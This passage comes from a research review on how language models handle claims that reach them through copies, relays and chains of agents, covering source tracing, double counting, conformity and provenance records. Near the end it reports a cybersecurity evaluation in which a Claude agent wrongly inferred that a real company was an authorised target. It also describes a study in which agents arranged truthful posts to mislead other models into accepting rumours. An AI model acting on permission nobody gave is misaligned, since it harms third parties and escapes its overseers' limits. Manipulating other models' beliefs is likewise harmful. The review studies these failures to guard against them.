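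The division between the models is more reliable than the percentages. Claude Opus wrote the scenarios and GPT-5.5 checked them, which might have favoured both, so the researchers had o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 30 more scenarios each. The ten commercial models divided the same way on the new sets, but GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 96% to 37% on one and 47% on the other.

### Changing two links

Haiku and Sonnet have some of the best results, but these may not reflect skill at tracing a claim to its source, because the weak-origin scenarios differ from the controls in two ways. Their pages share one origin, and that origin is visibly poor. A model could reject the melting point because the blog calls it a hunch, without noticing which pages cite which.

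To separate the two, Jiao and colleagues made 100 pairs of page sets in which every page reads like a neutral registry entry. The sets in each pair differ in only two citations, so that all citations lead back to a single entry in one set and to two independent entries in the other. In a separate question, they asked each model to name and count the original entries.

| Model | Called established, one origin | Called established, two origins | Named and counted the single origin correctly |
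|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 | 100 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 100 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72 | 66 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76 | 69 | 1 |

All figures are out of 100. The last column counts only answers that got both the entry and the number right. Haiku named the right entry in 89 sets but usually gave the wrong number. Only GPT-5.5, o3, Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their answers decisively when the links changed. Gemini, which the researchers tested separately, went from 18 to 99. Haiku accepted only 2 of 100 claims that came from an admitted guess or a similarly weak source, but 68 of 100 that came from a single registry entry.

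In a follow-up, the researchers kept both sets of links but changed the original pages to present their claims as personal guesses. No model then called more than 4 of 100 claims established, whether the pages led back to one guess or to two. The wording of the original page therefore affects all twelve models, while the links have a large effect on only three.

Given this, a low rate on the earlier test shows that a model detected the signs of a poor source and gave them weight. GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus also take the links into account when they answer. Haiku and Sonnet mostly don't, so they may well accept a claim from five pages that share one source if that source sounds respectable, as most press releases do.

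The changes between the two sets are better evidence than the absolute numbers. A registry entry may be good evidence, so it isn't obviously wrong to call a claim established based on one. A model with a low threshold for calling a claim established would then accept both sets even if it had followed every link. Gemini 2.5 Flash named and counted the single origin correctly in 84 of 100 sets and still accepted nearly everything. Either it didn't use what it had worked out, or one entry met its threshold. Asking models for a credence instead of a verdict could distinguish these explanations.

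### Knowing the better source and following it

An agent can also judge a report by how often its source has been right before. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) test how 13 models treat sources' past accuracy and independence in 500 invented scenarios. In a typical scenario, two sources disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. One source has been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four. The researchers ask the model which source has the better record and, in a separate conversation, which location the evidence supports. They then swap the two records and ask again.

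Most of the larger models could nearly always name the better source, but how much this affected their choices varied widely. The table gives results for seven models on the 300 most closely controlled scenarios. The last three columns show how many percentage points each model's choices moved.

| Model | Named the better source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of independence, first test | Effect of independence, second test |
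|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |

GPT-6 Sol chose the more accurate source every time. GPT-5.4 identified that source just as well, but swapping the sources' records hardly changed its choices. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as uniquely correct, because nothing in the scenario establishes where the binder is. Still, it is hard to defend giving no weight to a large difference in accuracy that the model can identify. Less relevant details did affect some models. Changing the paragraph order moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points.

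The pattern seems to reverse for independence. In the first test, GPT-5.4's choices moved by 70 points depending on whether two reports came from separate original records or a shared one, while GPT-6 Sol's barely moved. In the second test, which arranged the reports differently, GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by 42 points, so it does not always ignore independence.

The first test may show little effect of independence because of the track records it used. Both sources had the same record, either seven right out of eight or four out of eight. Taken at face value, a source that is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so two of them provide no evidence even if they are independent. A source that is right seven times in eight has a ratio of 7. One such report may be enough to settle a choice between two options, in which case a second would not change it. An agent that weighed everything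 correctly could therefore show almost no effect of independence. GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 94 points depending on whether the sources were good or no better than chance. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to independence even when both sources had been right only half the time, which is harder to justify.

Zhang and colleagues also had one messenger deliver the same report twice, which should make no difference. The repetition moved Opus 4.7's choices by 17 points in the same direction as independent evidence did. It moved GPT-6 Sol's by 23 points in the opposite direction, so repetition can apparently also count against a claim.

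The gap between recognising something and acting on it also appears outside questions about sources. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models externally supplied answers, such as a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when it is 127. On one set of logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong answers that they correctly rejected when asked to check them in separate trials. Correctly answering questions about where claims come from is therefore weak evidence that a model will use that knowledge.

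### Two papers from one trial

Medical research provides a test with real documents. One clinical trial often produces several papers, and a reader who counts each paper as a trial will overestimate the evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested five models for this mistake. In one case, the claim is that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency, and the model already has the main report of a trial called STRIVE. Two more papers are available, a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial, ARISE.

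When asked which paper came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 was right all ten times. It did equally well with treatments for asthma and kidney disease. In separate conversations, the researchers added only the later paper from the original trial and asked GPT-5.5 to assess the combined evidence. It marked that paper as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts, five for each treatment.

In 45 control runs, Krishna and colleagues added either an exact repeat or nothing new. GPT-5.5 never mistook either for new evidence, so it wasn't simply counting documents. It made the mistake only when the same trial appeared again with a new title and a new analysis. Such a paper can contain useful new details, so a model may reasonably change its assessment after reading it. The researchers counted an error only if the model called the paper independent.

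The main result rests on three medical claims, because five runs of one question count as only one question. GPT-5.5 made the same mistake, recognising a shared trial and then counting it twice, in four of five runs on each of two later claims. Two of the four smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, also made this mistake, but the smaller models' answers often broke the required format, so several comparisons are incomplete.

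GPT-5.5 was also the model that responded most strongly to the changed links in LaunderBench, where every page stated what it cited. In the medical test, it had to infer from details such as a trial's name that two papers had the same original source. It could make this inference when asked about the trials, but didn't use it when asked about the drug.

### Printing the same table twice

Exact repetition persuades many models too, especially smaller and older ones. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick one. The researchers added a source to each table and measured how far the model's probabilities moved. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media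 users.

Then they added a second copy of the social media user's table. This moved the models' preferences by 30 points on average, and all 13 now sided with the social media user against the government agency. Two further arrangements show what caused the change:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference | Side the models took |
|---|---|---|
| The table twice, from the same user | 30 points | Social media |
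| The table twice, from two different users | 34 points | Social media |
| The table once, with both users named above it | 6 points | Government |

The models responded strongly to the second printing, which adds no evidence, but barely to the second user, who might have checked the fact herself. Schuster and colleagues measured only the probabilities of the possible answers, so models that reason before answering might do better. Adding the option "Can't be answered" to the basic test, which had no repetition, changed the results little. Most of the models rarely chose it, although they couldn't know which table was right.

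Researchers studying conformity in language models usually show a model several people who agree on a wrong answer and see whether it adopts their answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the source altogether to test how much of this effect depends on the people. Six small open models answered multiple-choice questions, read six lines that asserted a wrong answer, and then answered again.

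| What the model read before answering again | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer suggested | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, attributed to six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same, attributed to a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity therefore occurs even without a group to conform to. Assertions without a speaker were at least as persuasive as those attributed to numbered people. This is worrying for an agent that handles relayed claims, because an assertion without a speaker has no provenance. The models also became confident in their new answers, giving them an average probability of 92%.

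More copies of a claim were not always more persuasive. In a smaller test with two of the models, a single line without a speaker overturned 91.6% of right answers, six identical lines overturned 74.7%, and six differently named speakers overturned 62.7%. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines start to look like tampering. Something similar may have happened with the news judges described earlier, two of which found ten reprints less convincing than three. Hu and Qu's models have at most nine billion parameters, so these percentages are a poor guide to larger models.

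### Invented pages and older models

Testing with invented claims stops a model from answering from memory, but it also removes the reputations of real websites, which a careful reader would use. Jiao and colleagues therefore collected 20 documented cases of false or unsupported claims that had spread by copying, such as the story that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. Given only pages that repeat the claims, GPT-4o-mini rated 12 of the 20 as established, and Opus rated one. The gap between the two models resembles the one for invented claims, although Opus had sometimes already learned that a story was false.

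The invented pages also have web addresses ending in ".example", a suffix reserved for illustrations. A model that notices this may hold back for that reason, without tracing the claim's sources. The suffix did make some models too cautious. In 13 of the 96 controls, Sonnet mentioned the addresses when it declined to call a well-supported claim established. But the suffix explains little of the models' restraint with weak claims. Among the five strictest models, at most 7 of 100 answers that held back on a weak claim mentioned that the material looked fictional without also mentioning the chain of sources. When Jiao and colleagues told Opus to treat the pages as genuine in another set of scenarios, it accepted 24 of 28 controls instead of 21, and still accepted none of the weak claims.

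The prompt in LaunderBench asks how well established the answer is, which users seldom do. Removing that request and the instruction to be accurate about the evidence made little difference to the models at either extreme. GPT-4o-mini called 95 of the 100 weak claims established, down from 96, and GPT-5.5 and Sonnet still called none established.

A more serious objection is that every page in LaunderBench names the pages it cites. Writing the citations into the text, instead of listing them separately, hardly affected the four models tested this way. But the researchers did not test pages with missing citations, and pages on the real web often copy without saying so. A search may also fail to find the original source. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, when the pages included the origin with its caveat, GPT-4o-mini called 2 claims established and Haiku called none established. When only the confident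 copies remained, GPT-4o-mini called 23 established and Haiku 5. The good results in LaunderBench therefore show what a model can do when it is given a claim's lineage.

On the other hand, current models may do better than these results suggest, because Jiao and colleagues collected their answers in June and July 2026 and developers have since released stronger models. Some of the newest give nearly exact answers when a prompt discloses which reports depend on one another. But greater size alone does not solve the problem, since Hu and Qu found that larger Qwen models abandoned more right answers than smaller ones.

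### Longer chains remain almost untested

Nearly all these results concern copies. LaunderBench's first test does vary the depth, but the correct label is "hearsay" for everyone from the third person onwards, so a model can get a perfect score and still trust the seventh person in the chain as much as the third.

Zhang and colleagues included 24 scenarios in which reports pass through two or three layers of relays. They give results only for a larger group of 120 scenarios with varied structures, so the effect of chain length is unknown. Separate results for the 24 might not reveal much, because the right discount is zero when relays pass everything on faithfully, as they do in these scenarios.

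LaunderBench's results for claims with weak origins weakly suggest that depth can even make a claim more convincing. In its linear scenarios, each page cites the one before, so the last page is four steps from the origin, while in its star scenarios every page is one step away. GPT-4.1 called the claim established in 33 of 34 linear scenarios and 7 of 33 stars. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 32 linear scenarios and 14 stars. But the two groups contain different claims, and the shared source is easier to spot in a star because every page names it. Either difference could explain the result even if depth had no effect.

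A direct test would keep the claim and its wording fixed, state how often each relay makes mistakes, and lengthen the chain. In the earlier pump example, a model's credence should fall from 68% after one link to 19% after ten. A model could fail by staying at 68%, or by falling below the 10% it started with. A harder version would leave out the error rate and show the model some earlier claims before and after they passed through similar relays. That would be closer to an agent's real position, since web pages and summaries don't come with error rates.

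## What is lost when one model passes a claim to another, and how can it be kept?

A chain of language models can lose almost every fact in a text, even when each model is told to preserve the meaning. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the story was about a bus fined $50,000 because a large rock had come loose from it. After a hundred, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation when a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

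The figure of 50,000 remained through all hundred rounds, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, and its currency changed too. A check that compares only names and numbers would miss most of these changes.

Mohamed and colleagues had a judge model split each version into separate facts and compare these with the original. On news stories, accuracy fell roughly five times as fast when the text was translated through Thai as through French, perhaps because the models had seen much less Thai in training. Accuracy fell further with more languages. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, only about 5% of the facts in the text still matched the original after ten rounds (fifty translations). Translation is a harsh test, but facts also disappeared steadily when the models only rephrased English text.

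### Texts that stop changing

The loss depended heavily on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In round trips through French at a temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly over the first two rounds and then levelled off. At the highest temperature tested, it kept falling. This is probably because a model with almost no randomness gives the same output for the same input. Once a round trip returns a text unchanged, every later round will do the same, preserving any errors from the first rounds.

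Chains with more randomness can also drift towards a particular kind of text. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, which had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They looked for "attractors", a term from research on human culture for states that texts approach from many different starting points.

To find an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the original. Suppose the final length is 300 characters plus 0.4 times the original length. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after one chain and 580 after a second, while a text of 200 characters grows to 380 and then 452. Both approach 500, which is 300 divided by (1 − 0.4), and each chain removes 60% of the remaining distance. The relay formula for yes-or-no messages has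 the same form, but there the chance of a correct message approaches 50%.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. The pull was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. It was also stronger for rude or hostile language than for length, and such language soon almost vanished. An angry complaint would probably reach the end of such a chain as a polite one, and the reader would lose a clue about how serious the problem was. Perez and colleagues didn't measure whether factual claims also converge. If they do, two long chains through one model could start from different claims and end in similar ones, so their agreement would be poor evidence.

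Cao and Dou arranged models in chains of five, each summarising the previous one's text. When the same model filled all five places, most of the damage happened in the first summary. Averaged over five small models, 75% of claims still had their original meaning after the first summary and 63% after the fifth. If every summary had distorted the same share of the surviving claims as the first did, only 23% would have survived. Perhaps a model changes a claim most when first putting it in its own words.

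A chain of five different models did worse. After the third model, 79% of claims kept their original meaning, but only 42% did after the fourth, Mistral 7B, and 31% after the fifth. The models always ran in the same order, so Mistral may have summarised poorly or may have received text that was hard to summarise. Either way, applying the same discount at each step would have been wrong for both kinds of chain.

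The models in all these chains had fewer than ten billion parameters or dated from 2024 or earlier, so their rates of loss are a poor guide to current commercial systems.

### Asking relays to be accurate

Mohamed and colleagues found that a prompt forbidding the model to add, omit or modify any detail preserved more facts than one that only asked it to translate.

How faithfully a chain of agents appears to preserve a message can depend on whether the agents are told to be accurate. Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a telephone game in which messages passed along a chain of 15 agents, each told to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that use language models to simulate human societies, repeated the game without those words, and the messages drifted from their original meaning significantly faster.

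The audit also reports no significant difference between agents without the accuracy instruction and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. This is weak evidence that the two groups behaved alike, because the estimated difference between them was larger than the estimated effect of the accuracy instruction, though much less certain.

The instruction to be exact is a flaw in a study of how people spread rumours, because few of them try to be. But it is an easy way to improve a system of agents. By contrast, Cao and Dou's request for a "verified" summary may have led their models to make claims sound more complete than they were. By the end of the mixed row, 29% of the claims had gained content.

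### Links that nobody reported

A model can add a false claim even when everything it has read is true. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had three agents select and arrange truthful material about six news events so that it suggested a rumour without stating it as fact. Other models then read the resulting posts, reported what had happened, and judged whether the posts supported the rumour.

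In one case, posts about the attack on *Charlie Hebdo* placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the scene near the beginning and later reported his death. The model concluded he was the first victim, although the posts did not establish the order of the deaths. In another, a count of 13 people appeared alongside reports of hostages in a Sydney café, and the model concluded there were 13 hostages.

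Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model rated its confidence in its own account of events at 80% or more and then accepted the rumour in at least half of all runs. Some of these rumours may have been true, but the models were wrong to treat them as established by posts that only suggested them.

These rates apply to posts that somebody arranged to mislead. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full procedure persuaded models 77% of the time, compared with 27% for posts that one agent wrote from a single prompt. Ordinary news coverage would presumably mislead models less often.

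Later checks removed few of the errors. Hu and colleagues ran each model five times and took a majority vote, but the vote still accepted 60 to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model that received the five reports and all the original posts accepted 58 to 70%. The five reports drew on the same posts, so their agreement showed only that the model tended to fill the gap in the same way.

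The researchers also built a monitor that labels each post according to whether it would establish the claim or merely make it plausible. The monitor raises an alarm when the posts strongly promote a claim but none establishes it alone. Passing its assessment to four models made their decisions more accurate by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. But the monitor can't detect when several posts together establish a claim. Even among comparison claims that were not rumours, it found a single post that established the claim in only 39% of cases.

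### The doubt behind an answer

Suppose one agent diagnoses a broken pump and another orders the parts. The first agent assigns a 51% probability to a worn bearing and 49% to a blown fuse, but the order form has a single field for the cause, so it enters "worn bearing". It would have entered the same words at 99%. The ordering agent can't tell a 51% diagnosis from a 99% one, so it has no reason to request another test.

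Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that most connections between agents work like this form. They carry a search query, a command or an answer, but not the alternatives the agent nearly chose. The loss is also misleading, because a complete form or a well-formed command looks as if somebody has checked it. Shi and colleagues call the result confidence laundering. The ordering agent could re-estimate the uncertainty from what it received, but it would be guessing at something the first agent already had.

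One experiment tested whether passing on doubt helps by comparing models that received a signal of the earlier model's uncertainty with models that did not. The signal reduced overconfidence in every model tested. This doesn't show that it improved their judgement, since a signal that made a model doubt everything would also reduce overconfidence.

The simplest signal is a single confidence score, but Shi and colleagues think it leaves out too much. A score of 60% might mean that the user's request was ambiguous, that the search found little, or that the agent was unsure which tool to use. The next agent should respond differently to each, by asking the user, searching again, or trying another tool. Scores are also hard to combine over several steps. A written explanation can give the reason for doubt, but its effect depends on how the model words it.

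Some researchers propose passing on part of the model's internal state along with the claim. They tested the idea with a small model, Qwen-1.5B, asking it each question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. Many different groups indicated uncertainty. They could recover this uncertainty better from the model's internal activity than from the answer alone, a score or a description in words.

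Even so, few systems could use this method today. It requires access to a model's internals and a receiving model that can interpret them, which rules out most combinations of commercial models from different companies. And the experiment measured how much a model's answers varied, not whether they were true. A written record that gives the reason for doubt is less complete, but any model can read it.

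### The judgement that GPT-4o left out of its summary

GPT-4o can recognise a weak source but fail to include that judgement in its summary. Jiao and colleagues showed this with the 100 LaunderBench scenarios in which several pages repeat a claim from one poor source. A model read the pages, wrote a short briefing and chose a label for how well supported the claim was. It then had to answer the user's question without seeing the pages.

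GPT-4o labelled 97 of the 100 claims as weak. Yet it called 76 of them established when it received only its own briefing, and 3 when the same briefing came with its own label attached.

| Answering model | Weak claims it labelled correctly | Called established, own briefing only | Called established, own briefing and label | Called established, briefing and label from Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
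| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

Opus labelled every weak claim correctly, and when the four models were given these labels, they called none of the 400 weak claims established. They also accepted all 384 well-supported claims in the matching controls, so the labels had not simply made them cautious.

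Jiao and colleagues describe these perfect scores as instruction following, and the results with wrong labels support this. When GPT-4.1-mini labelled the claims for all four models, it wrongly marked 41 of the 100 weak claims as resting on independent sources. In their 164 answers about those claims, the four models called the claim established 159 times. They never did so in their 236 answers about the 59 correctly labelled claims. A second opinion from another of these models would therefore have added almost nothing, because all four repeated the labeller's mistakes.

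#### How much of the reasoning to hand over

In another experiment, the answering model kept the pages and received varying amounts of help. Jiao and colleagues used 30 of the weak scenarios. The results for GPT-4o-mini, which made the mistake most often, show that a conclusion helped more than the evidence for it:

| What GPT-4o-mini received with the pages | Weak claims called established, out of 30 |
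|---|---|
| A full list of which page cites which | 22 |
| A list of the original sources | 6 |
| Its own written diagnosis | 4 |
| The type of source | 0 |
| How strongly it may assert the claim | 0 |

With only the list of citations, the model still had to work out that they all led to one page and that this weakened the claim. The labels in the last two rows made that reasoning unnecessary. Other models needed less help. GPT-4.1-mini mostly stopped making the mistake when instructed to trace the claim, and Claude Haiku hardly made it in the first place.

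Showing a model the original source doesn't always help with real web pages either. For ten of their 20 documented cases of copied claims, Jiao and colleagues also showed the models the unsourced Wikipedia edit in which the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still called seven of the ten claims established, treating the edit as one more source that agreed.

#### Keeping the label unchanged

A label can be written as an ordinary sentence. When software inserted Opus's judgement into a fixed English sentence, the scores were perfect, as they were with a structured data field. When Opus instead wrote a briefing explaining how well supported the claim was, the four models still rejected every weak claim but accepted only 344 of the 384 well-supported ones, because Opus sometimes added caveats that went beyond its own label. The fixed sentence avoided this because no model had a chance to rewrite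 the judgement.

The labeller doesn't have to be an expensive model either. Nine models, several of them cheap, labelled all 100 weak claims and all 96 controls correctly. The nine included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had described 29 of the weak claims as established when it was only answering the questions, so asking for the label as a separate task evidently helps. But a developer has to test a labeller on good claims as well as weak ones, because Mistral 7B labelled every weak claim correctly but also called 95 of the 96 controls weak.

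The experiments were simpler than most real work because each handoff carried a single claim. A research report may contain hundreds of claims, each with its own support, and a model that merges two claims has to decide what to do with their labels.

### A record that travels with the claim

The label in these tests had no option for a claim with one sound source that many pages repeat. The failed pump is such a case, with one competent engineer and two newsletters. Jiao and colleagues therefore added the number of independent sources to the record they released. In Cao and Dou's framework, a claim travels with its support status, source, evidence and history of transmission. Hu and colleagues recommend that agents also record which connections remain unresolved. A record for the pump that combines these ideas might look like this:

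| Entry | The failed pump |
|---|---|
| Original wording | "The pump has failed, but I have not checked the power supply." |
| Root | An engineer who saw the pump |
| Lineage | Engineer, colleague, company newsletter, summary |
| Changes on the way | The newsletter left out the remark about the power supply |
| Support status | One eyewitness, with a power fault not ruled out |
| Independent roots | 1 |

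The last entry prevents an agent from counting the second newsletter as a new witness. The lineage shows which relays could have made mistakes, and the entry for changes shows any mistake that somebody has already found. The support status includes the reason for doubt, so the ordering agent can see that an electrician would be more useful than another newsletter. If a relay adds something of its own, such as "because of a worn bearing", the record should mark it as an inference.

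The lineage should also include dates. In six of the ten Wikipedia cases, the article where the claim first appeared later cited pages that had copied the claim. Without dates, the article and the pages would seem to support each other.

An agent should be careful about what it enters as evidence, because a page can influence it without supporting its conclusion. Wang and colleagues propose a separate "candidate" link for cases where content may have passed from a document into a claim but nobody has established that it supports the claim. This prevents a page from being counted as a source just because the agent opened it.

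#### What the record achieved

Cao and Dou repeated their experiment with a record attached to each claim. The table shows what had happened to the claims after five models, as percentages:

| Result | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 62.7 | 97.0 | 31.3 | 95.7 |
| Content added | 14.7 | 0.5 | 28.9 | 0.7 |
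| Content removed | 3.9 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Contradicted | 11.4 | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.1 |
| Lost | 7.4 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 |

This is a very large improvement, but the experiment can't show which part of the record produced it. The models given the record also had to return the claim in a separate field, which may have encouraged them to copy it instead of summarising it. Testing a version with that field but no information about sources would show how much the source information contributed.

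All the claims in the experiment lacked adequate evidence. The framework succeeded in passing them on intact, along with the information that they were unsupported. It doesn't verify or block anything, so the last agent still has to take that lack of support into account.

The models did not always preserve the record itself. In the mixed row, Mistral returned a complete and correct record only 65% of the time. The next model, Granite, fully and correctly reproduced the record it received 99.9% of the time, but that record could already have been incomplete or wrong. Software that stores the record outside the models' text would avoid this problem, much as a fixed sentence protected the labels in LaunderBench.

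A stored record can still be wrong from the start, and somebody may alter it later. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed reported any protection against tampering. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tested a complete chain of provenance.

### When the claim is a permission

Suppose the manager of the waterworks tells an agent that it may order a new pump if an electrician rules out a power fault. After several handoffs, the ordering agent receives the words "pump replacement approved". This nearly describes the manager's decision, but it omits the condition. The agent does not have permission to order anything until an electrician has ruled out a power fault.

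Unlike a factual claim, a permission depends on somebody's authority. The ordering agent could find out whether the pump has failed by any reliable method, including inspecting it. But only someone with the authority to approve the purchase can give permission to buy a new pump, even if buying one is clearly a good idea. An agent without that authority can report the manager's approval but can't add to it, so three agents reporting the same approval don't make it any stronger.

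Lost conditions matter especially when the claim is a permission. If each of four relays drops the condition about the electrician one time in ten, the condition reaches the ordering agent only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Multiplying is correct in this case because a relay that never received the condition can't restore it. The record of a permission should therefore include who gave it, what it covers, any conditions and when it expires.

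An agent can also infer a permission that nobody gave. Hu and colleagues describe a cybersecurity evaluation, reported by Anthropic, in which a Claude agent concluded that a real company was part of an authorised exercise. The company's name resembled the fictional target's, and the agent could reach the company's systems from the exercise network. Both observations were accurate, but neither meant that the company had consented.

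## Can models be trained or instructed to weigh claims by their origin?

A record of where a claim came from helps an agent only if it affects what the agent concludes. The easiest way to make a model use what it reads is to add to the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues tested several additions on three Qwen models. These models could usually tell which of two disagreeing sources had the better track record, but they hardly ever changed their choice when the sources swapped track records.

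In each of 500 scenarios, the researchers inserted one of four texts just before the final question. The first was irrelevant text of similar length. The second restated the relevant facts in prose, such as how often each source had been right and which reports came from the same original record. The third listed those facts by source in a ledger. The fourth was the ledger plus a general rule to consider track records, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the timing of events. Under this rule, repeated reports from the same evidence are not independent corroboration. The rule gave no hint about which answer to choose.

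The table shows how many percentage points the models' choices moved when the two sources swapped records. The numbers 9B and 27B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

| Text added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
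| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

In the two larger models, repeating facts already in the prompt had a clear effect, and the rule had a much bigger one. Arranging the facts in a ledger instead of prose made no significant difference to this measure.

The 9B model never gave track records any weight, but the rule made it more sensitive to whether two reports came from separate original records or a shared one. That difference moved its choices by 36 points with the ledger and by 58 with the rule added. The rule raised this effect by about 19 points in each of the larger models. Restating the facts in prose had reduced the effect in all three models, so a text that makes a model weigh track records more can also make it weigh independence less.

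The rule also did not stop copies from affecting the models' choices. When one messenger delivered the same report twice, Qwen3.5-27B's choices moved by about 1 point without any added text. With the rule, they moved by 17 points, in the opposite direction to the shift caused by independent evidence.

All three models still answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled the answer. But the other scenarios have no single right answer, so nobody can say whether 65 points is too much or too little weight for a track record. Judging that requires questions with a known correct probability.

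### When counting each source once makes a model worse

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built such questions in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Each question concerns a yes-or-no fact and two sources. Each source has its own reading of the fact, which may be wrong, and three reports pass on that reading, each with its own chance of reversing it. Any single report has a 65% chance of being right in every question, but the questions differ in how closely the errors of reports from the same source are correlated.

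At a correlation of 0, the sources' readings are always right and each report contains its own errors, so all six reports are independent. At a correlation of 1, the reports reproduce the readings exactly and every error comes from a source, so the six reports count as only two. In the earlier logbook example, a correlation of 0 corresponds to a perfect log with careless readers, and a correlation of 1 to a faulty log with perfect readers. Shao and colleagues also tested correlations of 0.3 and 0.6.

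Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 50% that a pump has failed, and all six reports say that it has:

| Correlation within a source | Three agreeing reports are worth | Right credence | Credence if each source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports | 98% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 83% | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 78% | 78% |

The formula for correlated estimates in an earlier section gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the middle rows. These values are slightly off because the formula is for numerical estimates whose errors average out, and each report here is only a yes or a no.

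The prompt stated the prior probability, how the reports arose, all the error rates and the correlation, so a model had everything it needed to calculate the answer. Shao and colleagues put 744 such questions to each model at each correlation, then repeated them with an added instruction: "for each source, use only its earliest original report and count it once". They scored each answer by its squared distance from the right probability. The table shows the average scores, converted into typical errors in percentage points, for the models and three fixed rules.

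| Method | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: count all six reports as independent | 0 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Rule: count each source's first report | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Rule: count each source's majority once | 14 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, no instruction | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with instruction | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
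| Claude Haiku 5.5, no instruction | 12 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with instruction | 21 | 16 | 11 | 3 |

Without the instruction, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of the right answer in all but 3 of 5,952 attempts. They followed the instruction just as precisely, which is why it made their answers worse. At zero correlation, the instruction made them discard four of six independent reports, so their answers were only as good as a perfect reasoner's would be with two reports. At a correlation of 1, the discarded reports added no information, so the instruction did no harm.

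Haiku 5.5 had more room to improve, because it gave dependent reports too much weight. At a correlation of 1, it treated three agreeing reports from one source as 2.9 independent reports, when they were worth one. The instruction cut its typical error at that correlation from 18 points to 3, but nearly doubled the error at zero correlation. The instruction starts to reduce the error at a correlation somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

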